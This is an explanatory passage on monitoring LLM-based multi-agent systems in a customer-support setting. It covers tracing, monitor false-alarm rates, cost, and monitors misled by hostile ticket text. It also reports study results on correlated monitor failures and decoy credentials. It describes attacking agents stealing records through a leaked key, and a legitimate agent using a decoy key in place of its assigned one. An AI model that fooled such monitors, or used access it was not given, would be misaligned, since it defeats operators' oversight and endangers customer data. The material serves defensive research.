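Software for much of this exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tracing system that records which agent took each step and which tool it called. The system can also record a preview of the arguments and a hash, a short fingerprint that shows whether the text has changed. When one agent sends a message, the system can attach the identifier to it, then restore the identifier when another agent receives the message. At the support desk, the identifier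 would have to go into the notes file, because that text reaches other agents without a message.

Working systems don't always connect their records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that help staff monitor a company's IT. Each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Passing an identifier between the agents would let them follow the request directly. In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues described the same fragmentation for a person watching the screen. In their hypothetical example, one agent's display shows three tools and another's shows four, but no view shows the full sequence of eleven.

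One missing link can make a chain impossible to trace. For example, if the briefs are encrypted, as Codex's were in the summer of 2026, nobody can tell whether a brief contained a customer's words.

### False alarms

The Sentinel prototype gives an idea of how well a model can judge messages between agents. Gosmar and Dahl tested it on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Using Gemma 4 12B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, it detected 419 of the 500 attacks (84 percent) and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages (11 percent). Four simple text-matching rules detected only 130 attacks and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages. The model detected all 180 easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. It did worst on false or unsupported statements, the category closest to a customer's lie, detecting 68 of 100. It had to judge those from its own knowledge, which would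 not help it decide whether a manager had approved a refund.

Half of those messages were attacks, which is nothing like a normal day. If a share π of messages is hostile, and the monitor flags a share *r* of hostile messages and *f* of harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

π*r* ÷ (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

In the earlier invented example of 100 hostile tickets in 10,000, the monitor would catch about 84 and raise about 1,130 false alarms, so only one alarm in 14 would be real. At the rate that Nakibly and Babo measured on GitHub, one attack in 3.3 million items, the monitor would raise roughly 450,000 false alarms for each real one. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately wrote harmless messages that looked suspicious. But even if the false-alarm rate were a hundred times lower, there would still be about 4,500 false alarms for each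 real one at the GitHub rate.

The gateway can greatly improve these odds by limiting what the monitor examines. Suppose ten of the 100 hostile tickets succeed and produce ten of the 200 refunds for which the payment records show no duplicate charge. If the monitor examines only those 200 refunds and performs equally well on them, it catches about eight of the ten and raises about 22 false alarms. Staff then have about 30 alarms to read instead of about 1,200, and more than a quarter of them are real.

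If the company waits, the 90 hostile tickets that failed never reach the monitor, and their senders can try again. A lightweight check at the ticket reader could identify senders who keep submitting suspicious tickets.

Some alarms are false because the agent has already dealt with the problem. Pramod and colleagues included conversations in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have started doing harm. On most of the models they tried, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations.

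### Cost and delay

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every step soon becomes expensive. Suppose a job produces 50 messages of 200 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once processes 10,000 tokens. One that rereads everything so far at each message processes

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens,

or more than 25 times as many. For messages of similar length, doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the cost.

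Delay also affects where to place monitoring. On Gosmar and Dahl's laptop, the model took about nine seconds per message, while the text-matching rules took a fraction of a millisecond. Faster hardware would help, but a nine-second check before every message would make a chain of agents very slow, whereas the same delay before a refund would hardly matter. Gosmar and Dahl also tried letting the two most precise rules decide on their own and sending everything else to the model. This produced the same detections and false alarms as the model alone and saved 89 of the 1,000 model calls.

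At the support desk, fixed rules could therefore check every record change and outside email at the gateway and hold the unusual ones. A model would review only those, comparing each with the original ticket. The orchestrator's log would be useful mainly for investigating alarms and detecting when a job had drifted from the manager's request.

### When the monitor reads hostile text

A monitor that runs on a language model can itself be misled by a ticket. Withholding outside text from the monitor, as Claude Code does with its classifier, reduces that risk, but the monitor then cannot check a claim against the ticket.

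The company can let the monitor read the ticket and limit the harm its mistakes can do. The monitor needs no tools, and it should be able to hold a call but never to allow one that the fixed rules forbid. If a ticket misleads the monitor into passing a harmful call, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone. An attacker might still get it to hold legitimate refunds, which would annoy customers and waste the manager's time.

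A second monitor helps less if it fails on the same tickets as the first. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent of attacks would together miss only 4 percent if their mistakes were independent. If they run on the same model and read the same forged text, they may well make the same mistakes and together miss nearly 20 percent. A different kind of check, such as looking for the manager's approval in the system where managers enter approvals, probably helps more than having a second monitor read the same ticket.

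### Decoys

A decoy is a fake asset that nobody has an honest reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. The idea is well established in ordinary security. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it through fake accounts, files and database records to "honeywords", which are false passwords stored among the real ones. If someone steals the list and tries to use a honeyword, it sets off an alarm.

Decoys suit agents partly because nobody has to judge what a text means. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the model's context contains only fake credentials, while the software that runs the tools keeps the real ones. If a fake credential appears in the model's output, the company has evidence of a leak and has lost nothing of value.

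Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured how much a decoy adds. An attacking agent, running on a small open model, tried to export protected records from a test system that leaked a working key on one page. Each version of the system faced 20 attempts:

| Version of the system | Successful thefts | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked key left in place | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
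| Leak closed, decoy key in its place | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts, so the decoy couldn't add protection, but it would alert the company to the attack so that the company could block the attacker. The decoy's position mattered too. In two earlier single runs, an agent found the real key and never touched decoys placed elsewhere, so Ghifiardi moved the decoy to where the leak had been.

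The support desk could plant a fake customer record with an email address used nowhere else. No real complaint would involve that customer, so an agent that opened the record or wrote to the address would be worth investigating. The record could also expose an intruder who copied the database with a stolen key, which would not appear in any agent's log. It would not catch the false refund, which involves only a real customer and account.

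The assumption that honest users leave decoys alone is also weaker for agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating decoy use as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding in ways the company can reverse. In these tests, the block applied to one agent and expired after 15 minutes.
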